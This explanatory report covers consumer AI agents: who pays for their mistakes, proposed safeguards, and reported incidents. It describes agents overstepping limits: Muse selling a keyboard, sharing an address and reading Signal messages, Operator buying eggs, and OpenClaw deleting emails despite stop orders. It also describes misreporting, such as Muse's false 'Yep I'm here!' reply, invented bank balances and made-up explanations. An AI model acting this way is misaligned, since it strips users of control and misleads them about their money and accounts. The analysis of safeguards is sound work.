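Makers of agents generally put the risk on their users. Meta's terms hold users responsible for what Muse does, and Grok Bot's users are legally responsible for its calls, according to PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026). Finder's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?* found that all providers of agents that trade on brokerage accounts also put the risk on users. Traders are worse off than shoppers, since no seller will take back an investment because its price fell.

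Goodwin notes that, despite such terms, a user may still sue the company behind the agent for breach of contract or for exceeding the authority the user gave it. If Muse bought something without asking, the user could also cite Meta's promise that Muse checks first. But few people will sue over a shirt or a night in a hotel, so the terms often settle small disputes.

Credit card users can dispute a payment with their bank and ask for a chargeback, which reverses the payment. If the agent orders a blue shirt and the shop sends a red one, the user has a sound claim, just as if they had ordered it themselves, because the shop hasn't delivered what it agreed to. If the agent ordered the red shirt by mistake and the shop sent it, the claim is much weaker. Goodwin warns that customers have an incentive to describe a purchase they merely dislike as one they did not accept.

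If the chargeback succeeds, the merchant usually loses the money. Merchants with many chargebacks also risk penalties, or being dropped by the company that processes their card payments. Large merchants can pass some of this risk to the agent's maker by contract, but small shops seldom have the bargaining power to do this. A merchant can therefore lose money because of an agent's mistake even if it did nothing wrong and didn't know it was dealing with an agent.

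Speakers at an industry panel said companies had not agreed on how to handle refunds, returns or liability and were negotiating liability deal by deal (Kahn, 2026, *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them*). Ben Leventhal, who runs the restaurant rewards company Blackbird Labs, expected merchants to carry the risk of fraud for now, as they do for most online card sales. Matt Maher of the research firm M7 Innovations thought customers would blame the shop regardless of its terms. He said that if an agent bought him an unwanted blazer from Gap, he would complain to Gap and expect his money back.

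Because refunding a loyal customer may cost a shop less than arguing, many users are better off asking the shop for a refund before going to their bank. Some merchants avoid the risk by banning agents. United Airlines has banned AI bots from booking flights, partly because of unintended purchases (Here & Now, *United Airlines bans AI bots from booking flights*, 2026).

Banks have an interest in keeping these purchases classed as authorised. KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* reports that some of the largest banks have warned customers to be careful with shopping agents. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reports that American Express is the only credit card provider that covers incorrect purchases by AI. That November article relies on one expert, Aaron Painter, chief executive of the identity-verification company Nametag, and gives no details of the cover.

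Painter also advises people to give agents read-only access where possible, or a separate checking account with a small balance. The account limits how much an agent can spend, but payments from it fall under Regulation E, which gives the user less room to dispute them. A credit card gives the user better grounds for a dispute but exposes more money, unless the issuer lets the customer set a low limit. The card seems better for one-off purchases of goods that might arrive wrong, but a firm cap may matter more for an agent that makes many small payments unsupervised.

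Painter recommends responding to a wrong purchase by contacting the bank quickly, disputing the charge in writing, revoking the agent's access and taking screenshots of the transactions. The screenshots should include the original instruction, because the bank and the shop probably don't have it.

### Signed records, escrow and the AI AGENT Act

As a remedy, Luitel proposes sending the user's instruction along with the purchase. The agent's maker would turn the instruction into limits that other companies' software can check, such as searching for no more than 15 minutes, buying nothing and passing no purchasing power to another agent. The user would approve these limits before the agent starts. The maker would then digitally sign a record tying the limits to the user's account, the agent and the task, so others could verify who issued the record and whether anyone had altered it.

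Each request includes a reference number for the task, which every company keeps in its records. At checkout, the retailer's software compares the proposed order with the signed limits and refuses the sale because the user prohibited buying. The user receives a plain message that the agent attempted a purchase and the shop blocked it. The check at checkout is the most valuable part of the design because it prevents the loss, while the records only help to settle who should pay afterwards.

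Parts of this system already exist. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, creates records of the limits a user approved and the information each company received. It doesn't specify who bears a loss, how long companies must keep the records or how users can retrieve them. Visa requires companies that let users pay through agents to register, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce matching limits and preserve the transaction details. Goodwin suggests that agent makers also record what the customer reviewed, because a ticked box is weak evidence of that.

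Signed records work only if the shop reads them, and an agent that clicks through an ordinary website as if it were the customer may give the shop nothing to read. The records also cover only the conditions somebody wrote down. A signed record would have stopped the shirt order, but it would show that the one-hour connection complied with the traveller's request. Asking users to approve every term would prevent more of these mistakes, but it would remove much of the convenience that people want from an agent.

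A second proposal accepts that agents will make mistakes and arranges for someone to pay. Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, describes the Agentic Risk Standard, which researchers from Microsoft Research, Columbia University, Google DeepMind and two companies published in April. It has three layers:

- An escrow account holds the agent's service fee and releases it only after someone has verified the work.
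- The agent's provider posts collateral before it can touch the user's money.
- An underwriter can charge a premium and agree to reimburse the user if the agent fails.

Escrow suits a task such as writing a report, where the customer risks little more than the fee. It would do little for a hotel guest, because withholding a month's $20 subscription fee doesn't cover the cost of a $400 room. For tasks that move the user's own money, the researchers rely on underwriting. Their colleague Wenyue Hua of Microsoft Research contrasts underwriting with most safety research, which makes failures less likely but can't guarantee that a given user won't lose money.

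The guarantee pays out only if someone decides that the agent failed. A missing payment is easy to verify, but to judge the shirt purchase, the underwriter would need evidence of what the user told the agent to do, which the bank lacks. Pricing is the other obstacle, and the researchers call accurate risk models the main bottleneck. If an agent wrongly bought a $30 item once in every hundred purchases, and the insurer recovered nothing, cover would cost at least 30 cents per purchase. If the agent made that mistake once in every ten purchases, cover would cost at least $3. Without published failure rates, an insurer can't tell which rate applies.

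Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced the AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, on 21 July 2026. The bill defines a "custodial user agent" as one the user has authorised to act in a transparent, documented, limited and revocable way, and would generally require such agents to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to identify or develop ways to verify that a user authorised an agent and to keep records that others can audit.

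Those records would give the shirt's buyer better evidence against the agent's maker. But Luitel notes that the bill doesn't expressly require a chain of evidence across the maker, the retailer and the payment service, so the central gap in the example could remain. NIST's existing work wouldn't fill it soon either, because its February 2026 draft paper starts with agents that operate inside organisations and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources, including many consumer agents, for possible later work.

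The AI AGENT Act was still a bill when Luitel wrote about it in late August. Unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and a member of the next Congress would have to reintroduce it.

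## Sales, purchases and deletions the user had not approved

AI agents have exceeded the authority users gave them in real sales, purchases and email accounts. In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let the AI agent Muse run his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day. Muse agreed to sell a keyboard, gave the buyer Robb's home address and arranged a pickup that Robb didn't know about.

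### A keyboard sale without the seller

Robb had given Muse his building's address as the pickup location and asked it to handle inquiries, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026). He chose "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages, so Muse could reply without asking for his approval each time. Muse then accepted a buyer's offer that Robb later called a lowball price.

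Much of the timeline comes from a message that Muse wrote to Robb late that night. *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) describes a screenshot of the message that Robb published. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 p.m. and sent several messages, but nobody came down. At 9:27 Robb's account automatically replied "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was out. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse apologised to the buyer, again from Robb's account, and offered to try another day.

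The times above need some support from another source, because a model can get its own history wrong. The Guardian reviewed messages from the exchange and reported a wait of about 20 minutes, which is consistent with those times. Robb says Muse didn't ask him about the sale until the buyer had arrived. He told it never to agree to another pickup without checking with him, and he and the buyer eventually made amends.

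### Permission to reply, permission to sell

David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, responded on X that he had contacted Robb to investigate. He wrote that Meta had looked into similar reports before and had consistently found that Muse was following direct instructions and had asked for permission correctly. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) pointed out at the time that Robb's screenshots couldn't show whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or used ones he had already granted.

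Meta's review suggests that Muse used permissions Robb had already granted. Singleton said the review found "no breach of privacy controls", EconoTimes reported on 20 October. After examining the activity with Meta, Robb said his standing permission covered a reply template that contained the address. He gave the Associated Press a similar explanation, according to *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026). He had assumed that Muse would still check with him before accepting an offer or sharing the address.

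Meta's finding and Robb's complaint can both be right, because the finding is about what the software allowed Muse to do and the complaint is about what Robb meant to allow. Arntz (2026), in *Meta’s Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller’s home*, describes the underlying risk that an agent allowed to answer messages by itself may treat this as permission to share private details or promise that its user will meet someone. The permission was for messaging, and sellers on Marketplace make almost all their agreements by message.

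Muse had some reason to share the pickup address. Sellers enter one so that buyers can come, and a friend looking after the listing might well have given it to someone who had agreed to pay. But the friend would also have told Robb to expect a visitor. If Muse had sent a notice before the buyer set out, even one that needed no reply, Robb could have called off the visit.

Other parts of the episode are harder to justify by the permissions Robb had given. The claim that he was at home was false, whatever he had authorised. On another item, Muse seemingly suggested to a buyer that Robb would accept $100 less than his minimum. Meta acknowledged that error to the Associated Press but didn't comment further. The published accounts don't say whether Robb had also set a minimum for the keyboard, so the low price by itself doesn't show that Muse broke an instruction.

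It is also unclear which part of Meta's software wrote the replies. In March, Meta (2026) had introduced AI auto replies for Marketplace, which draw on a listing's description, availability, pickup location and price. Sellers can preview and edit these replies. Muse called the false message "my auto-reply", but it may not have used this feature.

Meta applies stricter rules to buying. Each purchase needs a separate approval, even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a payment method, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). Muse would therefore have to ask before buying a $5 cable, but with "Allow Always" switched on it could, without asking, sell the user's keyboard and tell a stranger where the user lived.

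Robb says Meta intends to make the Marketplace prompt clearer. That should help people who misjudge the setting when they first see it, but it will help less if someone understands the prompt and has forgotten it months later, while the agent is still using the permission. Robb later disconnected Muse from most of his apps, though he would consider turning it back on.

### A dozen eggs for $31.43

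An agent can also do more than the user wanted because the request was loosely worded. In February 2025 the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent at the time, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. Fowler recounts in *I let ChatGPT's new "agent" manage my life* (2025) that he wanted to know the price, but Operator ordered a dozen through the grocery service Instacart without his approval, for a total of $31.43. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards had failed, since Operator was supposed to ask before completing a purchase.

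"Find" can mean "show me what is available", but it can also mean "get", as in "find me a taxi". An agent that takes the second meaning will treat placing the order as the last step of the task. This is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for why Operator bought the eggs. It would not explain why the confirmation step didn't catch the order, as it should have however Operator understood the request.

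Users would be wise to add "don't buy anything", which removes the ambiguity with almost no effort. But they can't foresee every way an agent might interpret a request. Someone who asks an agent to "sort out" a double booking may want an explanation, a phone call or a cancellation, and may not know which until the agent has looked into it.

OpenAI folded Operator into a broader product, ChatGPT agent, in July 2025 and then retired the separate service. Its current wallet has a security check, so a payment made through it no longer depends on the model prompting the user for approval. But the check may not apply if the agent can order without the wallet, through a shop account that already holds the customer's card.

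### The instruction that fell out of memory

Summer Yue is a director of alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, at Meta Superintelligence Labs. In February 2026 she recounted on X what happened when she gave her inbox to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions by chat message. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. This instruction was much clearer than Fowler's, but the agent started deleting emails anyway. She sent messages from her phone ordering it to stop, and when these had no effect she ran to the computer to stop it there. The agent reported that it had binned or archived hundreds of emails.

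Yue had tested the same routine for weeks on a small practice inbox without trouble, and she attributed the failure to the size of her real inbox. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window. In a long task, emails, tool results and the agent's notes eventually fill this window. In a process called compaction, the agent software then has a model summarise the earlier conversation and replaces the original text with the summary so that work can continue.

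A user might begin a conversation with "suggest what to delete, but don't act until I say so", followed by the text of 2,000 emails. When the emails fill the model's context window, a summary that replaces them might read: "The user wants to clear out the inbox. Found 300 old newsletters that can go." This summary is accurate, but it omits the instruction to wait, so a model continuing from it has no indication that it needs the user's approval. A test on a small practice inbox may not reveal the problem, because a short task doesn't fill the context window.

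Yue's diagnosis is her own, and the agent's messages neither confirm nor refute it. When she asked whether it remembered her instruction, it replied that it did and that it had violated it. The reply is weak evidence that the agent disobeyed the instruction rather than forgot it, because her question had just brought the instruction up again.

The remedy is to store the restriction where compaction can't remove it. Software can reinsert the user's standing rules after each summary, which makes the model more likely to follow them. Removing the agent's ability to delete emails is more reliable. With read-only access to the inbox, OpenClaw could have produced the list of suggestions Yue wanted but couldn't have carried them out. OpenClaw's developers soon addressed the ignored orders to stop by expanding the list of phrases that abort a task, which now includes "stop openclaw". Ordinary software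 recognises these phrases, so stopping doesn't depend on the model.

### Where the agent should stop and ask

Operator and OpenClaw were both supposed to ask the user first, but both relied on the model to decide to ask. Muse has separate software that can hold an action until the user answers, but Robb's standing permission let Muse send a Marketplace message without asking him again.

The best time to ask for approval is right before an action that is hard to undo, once its details are final. When Robb chose "Allow Always", there was no buyer, price or time to approve. One later prompt could have covered all three: "Sell the keyboard to this buyer at this price, and have him come to your building at 9:15 tonight?" If Robb didn't answer, Muse would have to hold its reply, since he might be away from his phone and wouldn't have agreed to the sale.

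The same principle gives different stopping points for different tasks.

| Task | Work the agent can do alone | Stop before |
|---|---|---|
| Selling an item | Answer questions about condition and availability, turn down offers below the minimum | Accepting a price, giving out an address, agreeing to a visit |
| Buying groceries | Search, compare prices, fill the basket | Placing the order |
| Clearing an inbox | Read, sort, list what could go | Deleting anything, replying to anyone |

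When an agent sells things for a user, the software has to check the content of each message, because harmless replies and binding ones are sent the same way. A program can easily search outgoing messages for the user's home address and hold any that include it. It is harder to recognise that "sure, come by tonight" commits the user to a visit, because such a commitment can be worded in many ways. Detecting these commitments takes another language model, which will sometimes miss one.

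Users can set some of these limits themselves. Arntz suggests that people who only want help writing replies leave automatic sending off, and that sellers use a public meeting place. Using a public place helps even if every check fails, because an agent can't disclose a home address it has never received. He also recommends looking at who can receive what the agent sends, since "anyone who messages me" is a much larger audience than a list of people the user has approved.

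### How often the safeguard works

The *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety document OpenAI published at launch, reports a test of Operator on 607 tasks covering 20 categories of risky action. On average, the agent asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. An earlier version without this safeguard made mistakes on 13 of 100 typical tasks, and five of those mistakes were serious or hard to reverse.

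At 92%, the agent skips about one required confirmation in twelve. If the misses were independent, a user whose agent took 20 such actions would have about an 81% chance of at least one going through without confirmation. Most of those actions would be what the user wanted anyway, so this isn't a rate of harm. Still, OpenAI's test results gave reason to expect occasional unapproved purchases, and the egg purchase happened within weeks of the launch. The figure is for a model from early 2025 and doesn't show how well today's agents do.

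When an agent asks for approval, the user still has to read the question. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance and colleagues followed people for three weeks as they installed phone apps that triggered privacy warnings. They became much less likely to heed the warnings. Brain scans and eye tracking in the same project suggested that people process a warning less each time they see it, without deciding to ignore it. Compliance fell less when the warning's appearance kept changing.

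Agents' permission prompts are easy to approve without reading because they tend to look alike, they arrive while the user is doing something else, and nearly all of them concern actions that are fine. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its programming agent approve 93% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove that users had stopped reading, because a careful user would also approve most reasonable requests. But it shows that users seldom need to refuse, which makes it hard to keep paying attention.

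Anthropic responded by having a second model check most of the agent's actions. One of the examples that led Anthropic to build this checker resembles the egg purchase. An agent told to clean up old branches of a software project deleted branches on the shared server. In Anthropic's tests, the checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed about nine of 52 real cases (17%) in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. The sample is small and comes from programming, where an agent's commands are easier to inspect than a haggle over a keyboard. A checker that misses about one overreach in six is still useful as a second safeguard, but it is a poor reason to stop asking users for approval before a payment.

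### The case for asking less often

Each prompt also interrupts the user. As a rough guide, a prompt is worth showing if p × d × L is greater than c, where p is the chance that the action is unwanted, d is the chance that the user notices, L is the loss if the action goes ahead and c is the burden of the interruption.

An unnecessary question about a delivery slot can make a later question about payment less effective. In a hypothetical $30 order with a 2% chance of being wrong, a confirmation prompt saves 48 cents on average if the user reads carefully and catches 80% of mistakes, which may be worth a few seconds. If trivial questions have tired the user, who now catches only 10%, the prompt saves 6 cents. Meta's argument for letting Muse carry out lower-risk actions without asking relies on this effect.

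Waiting for the user's approval can also lose a sale, because a buyer who asks whether a keyboard is still available may message several sellers and deal with whoever answers first. If Muse had needed Robb's approval for each reply, he might as well have written the replies himself. An agent that works overnight or while its user is in a meeting is useful only if it can do most of a task without them.

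Frequent approval prompts can leave users worse off after a mistake. If a user taps "approve" without reading, the company has a record of consent that may count against the user in a dispute over who pays.

People who use agents a lot seem to move away from approving each step. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users of its programming agent let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, possibly because they watch the work and step in when something looks wrong. That suits a programmer at a screen, but Robb wasn't watching, and Yue's agent ignored her when she stepped in.

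Fixed limits can replace many prompts and don't depend on anyone's attention. Ordinary software could compare every offer with Robb's minimum price and block any lower one, without asking him or relying on the model to keep track of it. *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a similar approach to programming, in which Anthropic confined its agent to approved folders and network addresses. The agent could work freely within those limits, and the number of prompts fell by 84% in the company's internal use.

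Making actions reversible also helps. An agent that can move email to the trash but can't empty it needs less supervision than one that can delete email permanently. A ten-minute delay before a message is sent gives the user time to cancel it. Neither method helps much once a buyer has read the seller's home address, so the seller's agent should still ask before sending it.

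## False reports about purchases, balances and messages

A consumer agent acts in its user's accounts and also reports what is in them and what it has done there. In the weeks after its launch, Muse began sending Meta employees messages unrelated to their own affairs. Reuters published an investigation on 18 November 2026, based on more than two dozen internal posts in which staff described unwanted behaviour by the agent.

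One employee used Muse for regular updates on tides and fishing weather. In early November, it also sent him a message listing his balances as $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. According to Paul, he had never shared a bank account with Muse or discussed banking with it, and he was afraid the figures belonged to someone else. Muse also messaged other staff about childcare they hadn't requested, career advice they hadn't wanted and orders they hadn't placed.

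In a conversation about picking up a coffee table, the Muse AI agent offered to message the seller. The Meta employee who received the offer described the exchange as "not my conversation", according to *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026). *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026) reports that the conversation raised concern inside the company over a "possible cross-account context leak".

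Muse may have described orders that no shop received. The shop's order history would show whether an order exists. Another employee reported that Muse had actually booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. It is unclear from the published accounts what the stay cost or whether the employee had left a standing permission switched on.

### Meta's explanation

In early November, a member of Meta's Superintelligence team told the staff that Muse appeared to be hallucinating in response to built-in prompts that push it to engage users between sessions. He wrote that the hallucinations tended to involve "the most uncomfortable topics", such as finances and security. Some people had received updates on their Bitcoin balances.

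Meta spokesperson Daniel Roberts told Reuters that the examples were "isolated incidents". He said many of the messages that looked like account mix-ups were hallucinations and that Meta had already addressed them. Reuters couldn't establish whether Muse was giving people other users' data or making it up. Ma's article treats the random messages as confirmed hallucinations but doesn't identify who confirmed this.

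Meta's explanation deserves some weight because the company can inspect records that outsiders can't. But Meta also has an interest in the answer, since leaking a customer's bank balance would be much more serious than inventing one. Roberts's statement covered only "many" of the messages, which leaves some unexplained. The engineer's account fits the bank and Bitcoin balances well. It fits the coffee table less well because furniture isn't an uncomfortable topic, although a model that invents messages could easily invent one about an ordinary subject.

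### How common the messages are

Many of the posts came from a feedback group where employees report problems to the team building Muse. Few people would write to such a group when Muse worked correctly, so the posts can't be used to estimate how often it gets things right. Meta also says that employees have different versions of Muse from the public, with some functions that aren't available elsewhere, so they may have encountered faults that customers never saw. It is unclear from the published replies whether the built-in prompts also differed.

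Some errors probably never reached the group because nobody noticed them. The employee with the fishing updates knew something was wrong because he had never connected a bank account to Muse. A colleague who had connected accounts at both banks might have believed the figures. False messages are harder to notice when they are plausible, and they can then do more harm.

For these reasons, the posts show that the failures occur but not how often. Meta could estimate the rate by checking a random sample of Muse's messages against the accounts they describe. At Muse's size, even a very low rate would affect people. If a million users each received one message a day, and one message in 100,000 contained someone else's balance or an invented one, ten people a day would get a false report about their money.

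On launch day, before the posts, Paul reported that Meta was releasing Muse despite internal concerns that it mismanaged its access to sensitive personal data. Those concerns make the staff's suspicion of a leak understandable, but they aren't evidence that one happened.

### Leaked data or invented data

A personal agent's language model writes messages from text that software gathers, which may include the user's request, parts of earlier conversations and information from connected accounts. Information can leak between accounts if the software gathers the wrong person's data, because the model then accurately reports one person's balance to someone else. The software could also gather the right information but deliver the message to the wrong phone.

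A model can also hallucinate without any such fault. If the software tells it to send the user a helpful update when nothing has happened since the last one, the model may make something up to follow the instruction. It may report a bank balance because that is the kind of thing a personal assistant might mention. Exact figures make the message more convincing, but a model can make up $2,722.58 as easily as "about $2,700".

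The style of the messages doesn't show whether they were sent to the wrong person or invented. Waldvogel (2026), on the social network Mastodon, quotes a passage in which Reuters describes many of them as phrased like replies to questions the users had never asked. A misdirected reply would read that way, but an invented message might too, since chatbots mostly answer questions and can write an answer when there was no question.

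Meta says it isolates each agent in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in the cloud, which should stop one user's agent from opening another user's files. Mark Zuckerberg has cited this protection, along with users' control over which apps they connect, when dismissing calls for industry-wide AI safety standards. But messages have to leave the virtual machine to reach a phone, and isolation would not prevent a shared system outside it from confusing two accounts.

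The figures could also have a less alarming source. Developers often fill test accounts with made-up names and balances, and they put examples in prompts to show a model what a good message looks like. If Muse copied its figures from such material, the data the employee received would not belong to any real person. No public evidence points to this, but it is worth ruling out because staff use test versions of the product.

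### Evidence that would settle the question

For the two bank balances, investigators would need records from Meta's systems. The table compares what they could expect to find.

| Evidence | If another user's data leaked | If the model invented the data |
|---|---|---|
| Text the model received before it wrote the message | Contains both balances | Contains neither balance |
| Bank data that Muse held for other users | One user had both balances at the time | No user had both, except by coincidence |
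| Record of where the message went | May show a message meant for another account | Shows a message meant for this employee |

The model's input is the most useful of these records because it shows whether the model copied the balances or produced them itself. If the model copied them, investigators can trace where they came from. Investigators also need the delivery record, because a message meant for another customer but delivered to the wrong phone would have a normal input containing that customer's balances.

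Matching the figures against other users' accounts takes more care. Suppose a million Muse users had accounts at both banks, and each balance was equally likely to be any of the million possible amounts up to $10,000. An invented Capital One balance would match at least one user's by chance about 63% of the time, so a match on that balance alone would prove very little. The chance that at least one user matched both invented figures would be about one in a million. Real balances aren't spread so evenly, but a match on both would still be strong evidence of a leak.

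The search would have to cover the information Muse held when it sent the message, because balances change daily. It should also include figures that people had typed into a chat, because a search limited to connected bank accounts could miss a leak from a conversation.

Meta could also run the built-in prompts on empty accounts, where Muse has no access to personal data. If Muse still wrote about bank balances and childcare, that would prove it can invent such messages, but not that it invented this one. If the strange messages stopped after Meta removed the prompts, that would not be conclusive either, because a leak that occurred only in messages between sessions would also stop.

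Each message needs to be checked separately, because the bank balances could be made up even if the coffee table came from another person's chat. If the coffee table did come from another chat, there should be a real listing and a real user who had asked about it. Finding either would be much stronger evidence than an employee's suspicion.

In October, researchers accessed 6,800 shared Muse conversations, some of them containing internal company documents, and Meta suspended the sharing feature, according to *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed* (Washenko, 2026). The evidence is firmer here because the researchers had the conversations themselves, so a model couldn't have made them up. But the chats were exposed through a sharing feature, and the case doesn't show that Muse sends one user's data to another unprompted.

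### Why the user can't rely on the message

If the messages came from a data leak, Meta's engineers need to find the fault that mixes up accounts, and the company may have to tell the people whose data it exposed. If the agent invented the messages, Meta needs to change the prompts or the model. In either case, the employee reading about his money can't tell from the message that the balance isn't his.

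Someone who believed the message could easily make a costly decision. A user who had $400 in the account but was told it held $2,722.58 might let a rent payment go through and incur an overdraft fee. A false report of an order could lead someone to cancel a real one, or not to buy a present they think is already on its way. Muse's false payment error in the Marriott case carried a similar risk.

An agent's explanation of a false report can also be false, because the model generates it in the same way as the original message and may have no record of where a figure came from. If the employee had asked Muse about the Capital One balance, the reply could have been an apology, a claim to have read an email or a claim that he had connected the account. He would have had to check elsewhere to find out whether it was true.

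A better safeguard is to have ordinary software supply the facts. It could fetch the balance from the bank, insert the figure into the message and add the time of the check, so that the model writes only the words around it. The software could also block any message that states a balance when the user hasn't connected a bank. That rule would have stopped the message to the employee whether the figures were leaked or invented. If the user has connected a bank, the software would have to compare the figure with that user's own account before sending the message.

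Meta has promised a complete audit trail. It will be useful evidence if software automatically logs each time Muse opens a site or submits a form, but a summary that the model writes afterwards can contain the same errors as any of its other messages.

### A reminder about a message on Signal

In one of the posts, an employee objected to a message from Muse because it seemed to be true. Muse had reminded her on her personal phone to answer her sister, who had written to her on the encrypted messenger Signal. The employee called this "an extreme privacy violation" and wrote that she hadn't given Muse access to other apps and didn't recall being asked. A colleague who had received similar surprises found that his Muse on Android had, by default, a permission broad enough to explain them.

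Paul enlisted Signal staff and testers from the AI Now Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, to try to reproduce the access. Muse read Signal messages on an Android phone and an Apple laptop, using broad permissions granted during setup, but the same requests failed on an iPhone.

These tests are stronger evidence than the posts because they didn't depend on an employee's memory and included people outside Meta, which makes it less likely that the fault was confined to staff versions. They confirmed that Muse could access Signal. But the testers asked Muse to read the messages, while the employee received her reminder without asking for anything, so the tests don't show how often Muse accesses Signal unprompted.

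Meta replied that any Android app can request this permission and that users must opt in to it. On a Mac, it said, users have to click "allow" and then confirm the choice on a settings screen. This is hard to reconcile with the colleague's account of a default permission, unless the staff version worked differently or he agreed during setup without noticing what he was agreeing to. People often accept several requests in a row to get a new app working.

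Even someone who remembers agreeing may not have foreseen what Muse would be able to read. Setup screens ask for permission to use a function of the phone or computer, but don't list every app whose contents that function can reveal. Someone who hasn't linked Signal through Muse's own connection tool could also reasonably assume that Muse can't read it. Waldvogel also quotes Reuters's conclusion that Meta interprets users' permissions broadly. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta's Muse AI surprises users* warns that agents may behave unexpectedly once people have given them access to a lot of personal data.

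Signal's encryption can't prevent this, because it protects messages as they travel between phones, and the recipient's phone has to display them in readable form. The sister's privacy is also at stake. An agent on the other end of the conversation could read what she wrote, even though she had chosen an encrypted service and never agreed to anything Meta asked.

The case also shows why the source of a strange message can be hard to trace. Muse may have read an unexpected bank balance or delivery notice on the employee's own phone, while the employee might suspect that it leaked from another account or that Muse made it up. This probably doesn't explain the fishing chat, since the employee didn't recognise the balances as his. But employees can't conclude that information belongs to someone else just because they never told it to Muse.

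### The dispute over Apple Messages

In an earlier complaint, from late September 2026, Jason Aten, a columnist at the business magazine Inc., wrote that Muse had read private conversations in the Messages app on his Mac without his permission. Meta's head of communications, Andy Stone, disputed this. Heer (2026) explains in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS* that, according to Meta, Muse can read Messages only if the user gives it Full Disk Access, a Mac permission that opens nearly all the files on the computer, and turns on a Messages connection in Muse itself.

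Aten replied that he had explicitly declined to connect Messages, but that he later found the connection on in Muse's settings. Heer found the story confusing because Aten hadn't clearly described the circumstances.

The software developer Manton Reece tested Meta's technical claim on his own Mac. *Muse privacy and trust* (Reece, 2026) describes how he added test code to one of his apps, which, like Muse, runs outside the Mac's strictest security restrictions. The system blocked the app from reading the Messages database without Full Disk Access. An indirect attempt brought up a system prompt that Reece thinks Aten would have noticed. He is confident that Muse doesn't read the database without permission.

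His test supports Meta's account of Full Disk Access, which Apple's system enforces. It doesn't show whether Aten turned on the Messages connection, because Meta's software controls that switch within Muse. Aten could have given Muse Full Disk Access for another purpose, or without realising how much it covered, and still have declined to connect Messages. In *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening*, Tsai (2026) quotes another developer, Jeff Johnson, who believes that Aten granted the access and won't admit it, but the quotation contains no record of what happened on Aten's computer.

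Muse made the dispute harder to resolve. It first said it had seen the messages through Aten's notifications, which Reece considers a clear hallucination. If Aten had relied on that explanation, he would have changed his notification settings without blocking the way Muse actually got the messages. Reece cautions that a made-up explanation doesn't mean Meta is wrong about the permissions. He thinks it is now very hard to reconstruct what went wrong.

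Better records on the Mac would have helped. Tsai, who develops Mac software, points out that users can't see what an app has done with Full Disk Access. The permission is also all or nothing. His spam filter needs to read mail, but the permission also gives it access to private messages and browsing history, which it doesn't need. A person who gives an agent Full Disk Access to sort documents gives it the same access, and only the agent's own settings then keep it from reading the messages.

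In early October, Apple announced that it would tighten Full Disk Access so that granting it would require "very explicit user action". It warned that some developers' use of the permission could expose mail, messages and browsing history without users fully understanding this, and that the risk would grow as AI agents became more capable. The passages of Apple's notice that Heer reproduces don't name Muse, though he reads the notice as a clear response to Aten's complaint. In the week of the Reuters investigation, Apple changed its operating system to give people more control over how agents use their data.

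Apple's decision doesn't prove Aten right, because clearer controls would make sense even if he had granted the access by mistake. They would help most with such mistakes, and less when a user knowingly grants the permission for one purpose and the agent later uses it for another. In the Signal tests, Muse relied on other Mac permissions, so a stricter prompt for Full Disk Access alone would not have kept it out of those messages.

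## Restaurant bookings: repeated page requests and automated calls

JC Bahr-de Stefano, an investor at the venture capital firm Better Tomorrow Ventures, had an AI tool watch the reservation platform Resy for a table at 4 Charles Prime Rib, a sought-after restaurant in New York. 曾 (2026) reports in *AI開始替消費者搶餐廳訂位 餐飲業者得先整理自己的訂位流程* that the tool reached about 200 requests an hour, and that Resy judged this abnormal and temporarily suspended his account. Unlike the agents that bought eggs or deleted email, this one seems to have done what its user wanted, but it burdened Resy and other people looking for a table.

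曾's article is partly an advertisement for a Taiwanese company's booking software, so its details need support from other sources. Jackson (2026) provides some in *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?*, citing a CNN report of 23 September. Jackson describes an unnamed entrepreneur whom Resy banned in August because his agent looked for a table at the same restaurant "hundreds of times every hour of the day". This is almost certainly the case 曾 describes, although a ban is a heavier penalty than a temporary suspension.

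Neither account names the tool. Direct Message News reports that Instinct has got users banned from platforms, so it could be the tool, but the article doesn't link Instinct to this account.

### What 200 requests an hour adds up to

Polling means checking a page repeatedly to see whether it has changed. At 200 requests an hour, an agent checks every 18 seconds and notices a newly free table after nine seconds on average. Over a full day it sends Resy 4,800 requests, nearly all of which return no available table.

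One such agent would put almost no load on a large website. A thousand of them would send 200,000 requests an hour, or about 56 a second, all about one restaurant. If a hundred popular restaurants each attracted a thousand agents, the platform would receive more than 5,500 requests a second. The platform could reduce this load by serving a copy of the page saved a few seconds earlier, but the copy might show a table that somebody had just booked.

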